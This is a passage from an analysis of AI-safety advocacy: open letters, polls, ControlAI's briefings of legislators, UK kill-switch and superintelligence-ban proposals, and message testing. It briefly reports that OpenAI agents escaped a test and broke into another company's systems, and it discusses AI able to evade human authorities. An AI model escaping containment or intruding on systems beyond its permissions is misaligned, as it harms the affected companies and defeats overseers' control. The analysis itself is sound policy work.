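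*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) is much longer, with 33 principles under five headings. They cover topics including child protection, monopolies, privacy, the labelling of AI-generated content and criminal penalties for executives. One principle repeats the 2025 demand for a prohibition almost word for word. A coalition of conservative, progressive, labour and religious groups wrote the declaration in a series of workshops and ratified it in New Orleans, as Hardin (2026) describes in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*.

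| Text | Length | Ask | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | About 600 words | A halt of at least six months to training beyond GPT-4 | 31,810, with few from the leading labs |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | 22 words | No specific action | More than 350 at launch, including the heads of three leading labs |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | 30 words | A prohibition until two conditions hold | 134,015, including Hinton, Bengio, Bannon and Prince Harry |
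| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | About 800 words | 33 principles, including the prohibition | 908 people and 313 organisations |

### What a demand costs

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, criticised the pause letter for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed the one-sentence extinction statement, which has no technical detail. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, thought the lack of detail was a big part of the statement's appeal to lab leaders, because it made their technology sound powerful without limiting what they could do next.

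Hendrycks gave a more charitable explanation, saying that people might object to small details in a longer text and that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would dilute the message. The Columbia Journalism Review pointed out that the signatories also disagreed about what the danger would look like and how to prevent it. Both explanations can be true, because a sentence that commits nobody to anything suits people who disagree about the remedy as well as people who would rather not have one.

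The content of the two 2023 texts may not fully explain who signed each one. Hinton was still at Google in March and was holding back from criticising companies, so his absence from the pause letter may have had nothing to do with its demand. By May, two months of heavy coverage of the subject had probably made signing easier.

The 2025 statement is a better test. Its demand is far larger than a six-month pause, yet Hinton signed it, along with the Nobel laureates and a retired admiral. The launch announcement doesn't name the head of any leading AI company. A demand therefore seems to drive away the people it would restrict, but not eminent people in general. Losing those signatories still matters, because an official can dismiss an actor's warning about AI more easily than one from the people building it.

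That rule has exceptions. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft signed the declaration, including its prohibition. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, according to Fortune (2026). Insiders may be more willing to ask a government to act on the whole industry than to ask their own lab to stop.

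A demand gives officials something specific to do. The extinction statement makes no demand, so a minister who accepts it could respond with a research grant, a new agency or a treaty and claim each time to have followed it. Hendrycks said he hoped it would inspire more thought about policies, which left that work to others. The pause letter was more useful to officials, but it left "more powerful than GPT-4" undefined. Only after publication did FLI suggest that a limit on the computation used in training could serve as the threshold, and it published policy recommendations three weeks after the letter.

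The 2025 statement leaves even more open. It doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, how much public support is enough, or when a company counts as developing superintelligence. Stuart Russell, who signed it and co-wrote the standard AI textbook, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Most readers, though, would take a call for a prohibition to mean a ban. This ambiguity probably helped the statement attract such a range of signatories, since people who want a licensing system and people who want superintelligence never to exist can both sign it.

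The declaration resembles the menu of 30 interventions that Hendrycks wanted to avoid. Its length gives each group in the coalition something to care about, but a signature is weak evidence that the signer supports any single principle. FLI lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, among the supporters. In its own statement, the institute supports "the spirit" of the principles, affirms the five headings, and adds eight policies, mostly about workers. A legislator could not safely cite the institute as supporting a ban on superintelligence.

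### What the public thought of the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed American adults about the 22-word statement on 2 and 3 June 2023, within four days of its release. It recruited 2,503 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and analysed answers from the 2,407 who consented and passed its attention checks. People on such sites aren't typical of the country, so Rethink Priorities modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then used census-style data to estimate what all American adults would say. It estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. When the question was about support instead, the estimates were 58% for and 22% against.

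An estimated 68% of adults worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all, so at least 27% of adults must have agreed with the statement without being very worried. The level of worry had barely changed since April, which gives no sign that the statement alarmed the public, though it had been in the headlines for only three or four days.

The same survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median was 15%, and the most common answer was about 1%. In an earlier survey that offered verbal options instead of percentages, 66% had chosen "not at all likely". Opinion is unlikely to have moved so far in a few weeks, so the form of the question must explain most of the difference. Campaigners should therefore be wary of quoting any one of these numbers.

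Rethink Priorities recruited 1,101 new people on Prolific for *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, asked them to explain their answers, and sorted the explanations of the 342 who disagreed into themes. An explanation could fall under more than one theme.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
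| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| Humans will keep control of AI | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |

Some of this was a reaction to the wording. CAIS had invited readers to compare AI with nuclear war and pandemics, and many ranked it lower. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". People can hold that view and still want governments to act on AI. Others brought up climate change, and younger respondents were much more likely than older ones to say that other problems came first (43.3% against 27.8%). CAIS's comparison may also have won some people over by conveying the scale of the danger, and the researchers recommended experiments to find out. They also cautioned that people may not know their real reasons for disagreeing, and they didn't weight this sample to match the population. After the first survey, they had warned that people who agree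 with the statement may not support specific policies.

### Polls on a prohibition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) released a poll, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), alongside its 2025 statement. The poll surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October, before the statement's launch, and gave them short descriptions of the technical terms. It found that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI for now. Transformer, whose publisher receives money from FLI, reported that 30% said it should never be developed and 34% said it should be developed only once it is safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted fast, unregulated development.

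FLI's president, Max Tegmark, turned this into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". His 95% is everyone outside the 5%, including anyone who was unsure. The 64% is the poll's direct evidence of support for something like the statement's demand, and it is still a large majority.

For the declaration, the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) asked 1,004 likely voters to choose between pairs of opposing statements. In one pair, 80% chose to keep humans in charge with strong oversight and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. This was an easy choice because the statements didn't mention possible downsides of oversight, such as losing ground to a rival country or delaying a cure. On superintelligence, 69% wanted a prohibition until developers prove it safe.

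Other pollsters have since asked related questions. In September 2026, Data for Progress described a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence to more than 1,300 likely voters. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*, 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. The same month, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported on a survey of 2,051 adults. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. These results are compatible, because a voter can want better AI models and no superintelligence. But they suggest that support for a ban might fall once opponents argue that it would help China, a possibility FLI's polls don't test.

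### From signatures to policy

The labs did not pause in 2023. When the extinction statement came out, Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* noted that nobody had implemented the moratorium, and no government has imposed one since. The letter did reach Congress, where senators asked about a six-month moratorium at a hearing that May. Altman told them that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to in the next six months. He was describing OpenAI's existing schedule, not conceding to the letter.

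FLI claimed some influence elsewhere. Within days of the letter, another advocacy group asked the Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, called on governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. FLI said that UNESCO had used the letter to urge its members to act faster. That is plausible, but the framework predated the letter and does not include a pause.

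The 22-word extinction statement spread further among officials, perhaps because they could repeat it without having to do anything. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said his government was looking at it very carefully. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. Britain held the first international summit on AI safety in November, but nobody can say whether the summit would have happened without the statement. The heads of the three labs had already met President Biden and Vice President Harris in May, before they signed. Officials were hearing the same warning from them in private, though the statement made it easier to repeat in public.

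FLI has used its later texts to recruit supporters. A few months after the 2025 statement, it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign with a budget of up to $8 million. Combs's *'Protect what's human'* describes advertisements about children and workers, not superintelligence. Readers of the declaration can join a mailing list through the campaign's website, so FLI can ask them for more than a signature. Team Human, a later petition, also collects signatures from the public. ControlAI, a campaign group, has instead asked legislators to sign a statement, which puts on record the support of people who can act on its demands.

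No law can be credited to any of the four texts. The bill from Senator Sanders and Representative Casar is the proposed law that most closely matches one of the statements. It was announced eleven months after FLI's 2025 statement and would ban superintelligence outright, whereas FLI's prohibition could end if its two conditions were met. The statement had publicized the idea with signatures from well-known figures in both parties, which would have made it safer for a politician to propose. But Sanders had also met Yudkowsky and Soares, and AI company employees were issuing their own warnings that summer.

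### Signatories who keep building

Signatories don't have to do anything after signing. Musk signed the call for a pause and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. The lab heads who signed the extinction statement have kept building more powerful systems. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in its headline whether that warning was a marketing ploy, since saying that a product might end the world also makes it sound impressive.

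FLI's answer to the first complaint is that the labs are stuck in a race. It believed they would like to pause but felt they couldn't while competitors continued, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve the pressure. On this view, a lab head can sincerely sign a warning and keep building. That makes the signature more believable, but it also makes a statement with no demand less useful, because only an agreement or a law could get the labs out of the race. Marketing might explain why executives signed, but it doesn't explain the signatures of Hinton, who had just left Google so he could speak freely, or of the many professors with no AI product to sell.

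Other critics said that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about what companies are doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous computer in the Terminator films. Meyer was more worried about AI slowly damaging society, as he thought social media had, and feared that a moral panic would produce bad policy. FLI replied that the two concerns "are not mutually exclusive" and pointed to its work on the EU's AI Act and on misleading claims about AI. CAIS likewise said that governments must address present harms and prepare for later ones. FLI's pause letter had cited a paper by Bender as evidence that AI poses profound risks, but the citation did not win over critics who rejected the letter's priorities.

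*From Catastrophic to Concrete* makes a different criticism, that warnings of extinction won't build the civil society movement AI policy needs. This applies less to the 2023 statement, which CAIS wrote partly to get experts talking, than to using the same sentence in a mass campaign. The declaration seems to take both criticisms into account. It combines the ban on superintelligence with a requirement to test chatbots for whether they increase suicidal thoughts, and a parent who has never heard of superintelligence may sign for the testing requirement alone.

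## Briefing legislators one by one: ControlAI

ControlAI, a nonprofit with staff in London, asks legislators for meetings. An open letter, by contrast, reaches most legislators through the news, if at all. ControlAI's strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, has two parts. The group drafts specific policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. It also tries to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and asks each of them to take a public position.

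ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, argued on the forum LessWrong, posting as Andrea (2026), that preventing superintelligence will take a coalition of countries that fear it at least as much as nuclear war. He thinks these countries could enforce a ban with inspections and sanctions, but that governments will accept the burden only if their decision-makers really understand the danger. When ControlAI started, he wrote, almost nobody was telling lawmakers about it. The plan therefore assumes that lawmakers' lack of awareness is the main obstacle. MIRI makes a similar assumption about direct persuasion, and both face the objection that a convinced legislator may lack a majority.

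### From cold email to Parliament

ControlAI began its British campaign in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts. It runs the campaign as a five-stage funnel. Its advisers cold-email parliamentarians to ask for a meeting. Those who agree get a briefing on extinction risk, online or in person, and are then asked to sign a short statement. ControlAI encourages signatories to speak publicly in their own words and, finally, to act in Parliament by securing a debate or proposing an amendment.

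Each stage is riskier for the politician than the one before. Few people notice one name in a list of a hundred, but opponents can quote a speech about human extinction at the next election. By May 2026 the briefings had led to 125 signatures and about 20 public statements. If each statement came from a different signatory, roughly one in six signatories had made one.

The text they sign has three short paragraphs. The signatories first note that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They then credit specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, with helping growth, innovation and public services, but warn that superintelligent AI would compromise national and global security. They conclude that the UK can have the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise to introduce binding regulation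 of the most powerful systems.

The wording makes this text easy to sign. On extinction, the politician only repeats what experts have said, which has been on public record since the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. Their own claim is about national security, where legislators are used to acting on uncertain warnings. The praise for specialised AI protects them from the charge of opposing technology or growth. The promise comes from the governing Labour Party's manifesto, as the Labour MP Alex Sobel reminded party members in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). A Labour member can therefore sign without departing from party policy, and an opposition member can sign to point out that the government hasn't delivered.

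The same features make a signature weaker evidence than it looks. The statement contains no call for a ban on superintelligence, and someone who doubts the extinction argument could sign it honestly. ControlAI says it briefs lawmakers "without mincing words", so it is blunter in meetings than in the statement. MIRI, by contrast, used its book's most alarming claim as the title.

### The figures to May 2026

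Most of the detailed numbers come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, which lgonza and a co-author wrote as members of Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that works with ControlAI. Of the 125 people who had signed by 5 May 2026, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the House of Commons and the House of Lords. The other 32 sat in the UK's devolved legislatures. About three full-time advocates did the parliamentary work. The two rates that the authors emphasise follow from these figures:

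125 signatories ÷ 16 months × 12 = about 94 a year

94 a year ÷ 3 advocates = about 31 per advocate a year

The second rate depends heavily on whom ControlAI counts as an advocate. ControlAI had 9 to 15 employees over the period, and some of those not counted presumably helped with drafting, research or publicity. Counting one more person would cut the rate to about 23.

ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters signed after a briefing. That rate excludes anyone who signed by email or before the meeting. If each meeting had been with one unconvinced politician, 160 meetings at 48.5% would have produced about 78 signatures. The other 47 or so signatures probably include some from people who signed without a briefing, perhaps because a colleague had signed or because they already agreed. The rate also covers only politicians who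 accepted an invitation, and they were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored theirs. A full account of the process, from first contact to signature, would also need the number of cold emails sent for each meeting obtained.

A conversion rate of about half is still high for such an unfamiliar subject. According to Andrea, ControlAI often met lawmakers who had never heard of the danger and left with their support. This suggests that many of them were unaware of the issue rather than opposed to acting on it, and that a personal visit ending in one specific request can win their support. But some may have signed mainly to be polite to their visitor.

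ControlAI also sponsors online videos and gives the public tools for writing to their representatives. Its British subscribers have sent more than 10,000 emails, and the Torchbearer comparison attributes only 5 to 10 signatures to these emails. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails, compared with roughly one for every two briefings.

The emails may have had more effect than this suggests, and they took very little of ControlAI's staff time. If an email persuaded an MP to accept a meeting, the signature would count as a result of the meeting. Most of the emails also came from mid-2025 onwards, when recruitment was well under way. Even so, the result does not fit well with the surveys of congressional staff that Wiblin cited. One possible explanation is that emails written with a campaign's tool tend to resemble the form letters he warned about.

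### Eight other campaigns

To find out whether 125 signatures is a lot, lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Two did not recruit parliamentarians. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign asked local councillors to sign a pledge, and Greenpeace collected pledges from voters door to door. The table uses the comparison's figures for the other six, with rates calculated from its totals and staff estimates.

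| Campaign | Parliamentarians | Period | Per year | Parliamentary advocates | Per advocate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | about 3 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2 | 8–33 |
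| Conservative Environment Network | 130 at peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 | 1–2 |

The authors concluded that direct briefing produced more endorsements per advocate than any other method except, perhaps, the one the People's Pledge used. Their own staffing estimates don't quite support this. Zero Hour, the campaign they consider most like ControlAI, had a higher rate than ControlAI if it had one parliamentary advocate rather than two. ControlAI recruited about twice as many people a year as Zero Hour, but with one and a half to three times as many advocates.

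They also argue, persuasively, that ControlAI had a harder start than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask. Boris Johnson signed the People's Pledge within ten days of its launch, and 61% of the public already wanted a referendum. The Big Ask, which Friends of the Earth ran from 2005, had the singer Thom Yorke at its launch and later gathered about 200,000 letter-writers and more than a hundred allied organisations. ControlAI had no insiders, celebrities or public demand behind it, and they could find only one sitting legislator in the world who had signed a statement on AI extinction risk before its campaign.

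The campaigns differ in how much they ask of signatories, and the comparison is much weaker here. MPs supported the Big Ask by signing an early day motion, a parliamentary notice that commits them to almost nothing. Members of the Conservative Environment Network accept only broad principles. The paper rates ControlAI's request as demanding because it concerns controversial regulation of a technical subject. But ControlAI asks the government to keep a manifesto promise, while Zero Hour asks for support for a particular bill.

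All 87 supporters of the People's Pledge were MPs, while ControlAI had about 46 MPs after 16 months, or around 35 a year. Counting only MPs, the People's Pledge gained supporters more than twice as fast. This matters because peers and members of devolved legislatures can be useful allies but have no vote in the Commons. Comparing ControlAI's first 16 months with other campaigns' averages over 5 or 40 years also favours ControlAI, because the politicians who are easiest to persuade tend to sign early.

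Some of ControlAI's staff founded and belong to Torchbearer Community, and the data came largely from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. The paper discloses all of this and asks for criticism. It also acknowledges that the number of politicians who would have reached similar views anyway is unknown. News about AI grew throughout the period, and there was no randomly chosen group of unbriefed members for comparison. With about 1,400 members to choose from, ControlAI could easily have created one at the start by randomising the order of its invitations.

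### Debates, a kill switch and a ban

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. On 8 January, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), one peer asked the government to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. These requests match ControlAI's aims and go well beyond the signed statement. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath led a debate on an international moratorium. In that debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a peer who had co-chaired Parliament's all-party group on AI for nine years said he was "increasingly alarmed". He probably did not need ControlAI to introduce him to the subject, though ControlAI may have helped to get the debate held.

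Ministers revealed little about their position. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a minister told the Lords in January of that year that the definition of superintelligence, and whether anyone could achieve it, were still being debated.

In March Sobel, who had signed ControlAI's statement, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. ControlAI helped him draft the amendment, and 11 other MPs sponsored it: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent. The text, in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), would let ministers take powers to shut down a data centre or an AI system in an emergency. Operators would have to install the necessary equipment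 and hold regular drills. A minister who used the power would have to report to Parliament within seven days, and the company could go to the High Court.

The power would do less about superintelligence than the newspapers' name for it, a "kill switch", suggests. An emergency exists under NC12 only if an AI system has contributed to a security or operational failure that poses a catastrophic risk, and the system must already be available to many people in Britain or to essential services. As drafted, the power doesn't seem to cover a system that a company is still training in private, although Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems* quoted Miotti as saying that it would also help if the government believed someone was developing superintelligence on British soil. Superintelligence appears only in a duty to publish reports every six months on possible causes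 of emergencies. ControlAI still valued its inclusion because this would put a definition of superintelligence into law.

The Commons debated the amendment, NC12, on 16 June. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2026) records Sobel comparing the small cost of preparing data centres with the damage of one large attack. He said he would not push NC12 to a vote and asked the minister to consider adding it to the bill. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists the three amendments that went to a vote that day, all of which lost by margins of between 84 and 178 votes. Sobel would almost certainly have lost as well, and a heavy defeat would have shown ministers how few MPs were ready to defy them. Not forcing a vote avoided this, but it also gave ministers no reason to negotiate.

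Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, revived the idea when the bill reached the Lords, but the government rejected it in September. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which cites the BBC, the government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or build it elsewhere. This is a good objection to relying on a national switch against superintelligence, since most of the leading companies are American, but it is a poor one in the case Sobel described. If an AI system running in a British data centre is attacking British hospitals or power stations, turning off that data centre might well help.

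In October the government tabled an AI amendment of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as finding out how AI security incidents happen and preventing more of them. Smith (2026) wrote in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In that respect it goes further than NC12. The bill was still not law on 1 December. NC12 may have helped make the bill an obvious place for AI rules, but OpenAI's agents had also escaped from a test during the summer and broken into another company's systems, which would have given any government a reason to act.

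### The Sobel bill

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had written. The bill would ban anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligence in the UK and create powers to monitor and restrict its "precursors", meaning the resources and inputs that could contribute to building it. It would also commit the UK to seeking an international ban.

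The bill defines superintelligence as an AI system able to do serious damage to British security because it can neutralise or get around the human authorities responsible (quoted in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). This improves on the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which had no definition. But nobody can safely confirm that a system fits the definition by letting it try to do such damage. In practice, a regulator would have to rely mainly on the precursor powers, and how much ordinary AI research they covered would depend on how the regulator used them.

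Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers published a letter asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. Such signatories are useful messengers because a minister can't easily dismiss them as outsiders who don't understand government.

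The letter also gives some idea of how committed the earlier signatories were. In May, 93 members of the two Houses had signed the milder statement. If all the letter's signatories came from that group, about three-quarters of the group had moved within months from supporting regulation to supporting a ban. The true share is probably lower, since some of the letter's signatories were probably new, but signing the letter is still better evidence of conviction than signing the statement was.

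Miotti pointed out in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that the letter came three days after an Anthropic engineer resigned with a public warning, and presented this as a sign of how fast politics can move. The timing also makes it hard to separate the effect of about 21 months of briefings from the effect of that week's news. Both were probably necessary, because ControlAI already had a finished bill and a list of sympathetic members when the news broke.

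Sobel had used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but doesn't give the bill any government time. On the day he introduced the bill, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that ministers would not support it but might consider narrower measures on national security. Parliament set the second reading, the first full debate on a bill's principles, for 13 November. Mondaq's legal commentary *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged the bill unlikely to get much further without government backing, and superintelligence remains legal in Britain. Sobel wrote for PoliticsHome that the bill would compel the government "to reckon with the threats on our doorstep", but he didn't promise that it would pass.

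### Canada, Germany and the United States

ControlAI regards Britain as a proof of concept and has begun to copy the method elsewhere. It has one staff member in Germany. In Canada, one staff member met 100 lawmakers in about nine months, or about 11 a month, compared with about 10 meetings a month for the three British advocates combined. The Canadian Parliament then held a series of hearings on AI risk, which ControlAI says its work led to. If so, its briefings also gave two other groups an official audience, since the witnesses included Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute as well as Miotti. The Canadian results suggest that the early stages of the funnel don't depend on anything specific to Westminster, but they don't yet show that signatures or laws will follow.

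In the United States, ControlAI met 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months, with the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff. It also gave offices in both parties a draft bill that would ban superintelligence but leave other AI development alone. In September, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar introduced a broader bill that would also pause advanced AI development, which it defines by the amount of computation used in training, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) said the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The House and Senate versions were both in committee in November, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026).

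Drafting laws also made ControlAI a target. *Dirty Little Secret Comes Out About Bernie Sander's 'Doomer' Push* (2026), an article on the conservative American website RedState, repeated a claim that the Sanders bill "was drafted in London". The claim exaggerates its source, a sentence in TIME reporting that ControlAI wrote the British bill and consulted on the American one. The article also highlighted ControlAI's support from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. Briefings work partly because the public sees the legislator as the messenger. When attention shifts to ControlAI, opponents can easily present the legislator's view as somebody else's because the group is foreign and has a rich backer.

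### Whether backbenchers move ministers

Ministers decide most of what becomes law in Britain, but ControlAI has mostly talked to people who aren't ministers. From October 2024 to December 2025, AI companies and their allies had at least 530 documented meetings with ministers about AI. The Torchbearer comparison found about one such meeting for ControlAI. Industry had 314 such meetings at the science and technology department, which then led on AI policy, and industry voices outnumbered all others there by 8.7 to 1.

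The paper acknowledges that this isn't a like-for-like comparison, because it sets the industry's meetings with ministers against a campaign aimed at backbenchers, whose meetings nobody has to disclose. Ministers also have ordinary reasons to see AI companies, such as a new data centre, and a meeting isn't proof of influence. But the gap does show that the industry has a regular chance to argue to the responsible minister that a proposal is unworkable. A backbencher who has had one briefing from ControlAI will struggle to answer a minister who has heard the industry's case every week.

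Backbenchers have influenced governments before. The Big Ask, a climate campaign, won the signatures of 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. In 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions and voted for a referendum on the EU, which Britain eventually held. By comparison, ControlAI's 46 or so MPs were about 7% of the Commons in May, and none has yet had to vote against their party on superintelligence.

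The government's language has still changed. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was at a tipping point and that humans must always keep control of AI. He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety through the G20. The letter from the 70 parliamentarians had asked him to use the G20 presidency, so ControlAI could fairly see this as a partial success.

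But 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* attributes Burnham's assessment to conversations with the government's own AI Security Institute and the heads of AI companies. He had spoken to the leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier. An AI-assisted cyberattack had also just disrupted the department that pays Britain's benefits and pensions. The conversations and the attack are enough to explain the change without the backbenchers, though two debates, an amendment and a bill may have made it politically easier.

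His proposal is also much weaker than what they had asked for, because a company could comply with it fully and still be trying to build a superintelligence. His guardrails would require developers to be open about risks, let independent experts check their work, and ensure that people can intervene when a system goes wrong.

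## Jobs and children instead of extinction: message tests and advertising

ControlAI warns legislators about extinction, and roughly half of those who are unconvinced sign its statement after a briefing. The Seismic Foundation, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes as a group of marketing veterans now focused on AI safety, doubts that the same warning can rouse the public. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Philip Trippenbach of Seismic and three co-authors, argues that most people turn away from talk of extinction and that campaigners should build a mass movement by talking about jobs and children instead.

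### Why people might turn away

The paper's first reason is that people avoid reminders of death. According to terror management theory, from psychology, people reminded of their own death defend themselves by clinging to their existing beliefs and dismissing the message. The paper argues that the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* catches people's attention and then triggers this defence. It cites research on cancer care and advertising but none on AI, and acknowledges that applying the theory to AI is an inference. At the Harvard lecture on the book, far more listeners raised their estimate of the danger than lowered it, though they had chosen to attend.

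One of the paper's examples also counts against its argument. The paper credits *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with mobilising the public, yet few films can have reminded viewers of death more forcefully. The paper explains that nuclear war felt real to viewers in 1983 because they had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is plausible, but it suggests that engagement depends on whether a danger feels real, and that a reminder of death need not prevent it.

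People also underestimate exponential growth, meaning growth by repeated doubling. Experiments since the 1970s have found this even among educated people who know about the bias. The paper infers that the public will find it far-fetched that AI could soon improve itself very quickly. The bias is well supported, but its importance here is doubtful, because most Americans already think AI is developing too fast and didn't need to understand exponential growth to think so.

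The remaining reason is that people engage less with what isn't connected to their own lives. The underlying research, which is mostly about memory, finds that people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. The authors extend this to whether people will care and act. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Films such as *The Terminator* help people imagine one, but the authors worry that these films also make it look like entertainment.

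Google search data fits this last reason best. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked at a low level when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in May 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" rose much more when the news covered people who had killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots, including 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III in October 2024 and 16-year-old Adam Raine in August 2025. Searches for "AI regulation" clearly rose only after the coverage of Raine's death. But people often use Google to look up a news story, and someone frightened by a warning about extinction has little reason to type "AI extinction". The paper calls this data illustrative.

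The polls are harder to interpret. The authors say that about 60% of people are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this share has held steady. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong essay by a technology founder new to the field, cites a fall from 67% to 36% in two years in Seismic's own survey. The questions probably differed. Neither figure suggests that three years of warnings raised concern, but the polls can't show how concerned people would have been without them.

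### Eighteen messages, best and worst

Seismic tested its advice on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. It wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. It kept the messages similar in length, recruited people through online survey panels, and weighted their answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

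Seismic wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. It used a method called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. If Seismic had asked people to score each message out of ten instead, many would have given high marks to everything.

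The number of times each message appeared follows from the design:

15 questions × 4 messages = 60 showings per respondent

60 ÷ 18 messages = about 3.3 showings of each message per respondent

60 × 1,063 respondents ÷ 18 = about 3,543 showings of each message in all

The simplest score for a message subtracts its "least compelling" picks from its "most compelling" picks and divides by its showings:

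score = (best picks − worst picks) ÷ showings

Scores range from +1, for a message that everyone always picks as best, to −1, for one that everyone always picks as worst. If people chose at random, every message would score about 0. The picks in this table are invented.

| Message | Showings | Best picks | Worst picks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 3,543 | 1,240 (35%) | 532 (15%) | +0.20 |
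| Divisive | 3,543 | 1,417 (40%) | 1,417 (40%) | 0 |
| Forgettable | 3,543 | 177 (5%) | 177 (5%) | 0 |

The divisive message and the forgettable one get the same score, although a campaign looking for a few thousand committed volunteers would much prefer the divisive one. Every question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores have to average about zero whether the eighteen messages are brilliant or dull.

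Jobs came first in Seismic's ranking, children second and weapons of mass destruction third. Inequality and mental health ranked lower, and existential risk came last. The third-place result doesn't fit well with the theory about death, since a message about weapons of mass destruction also reminds people that they could die. Seismic suggests that world events had raised that message's score.

The results also varied by group:

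| Group | Result |
|---|---|
| 65 and over | Strongest response to jobs and children |
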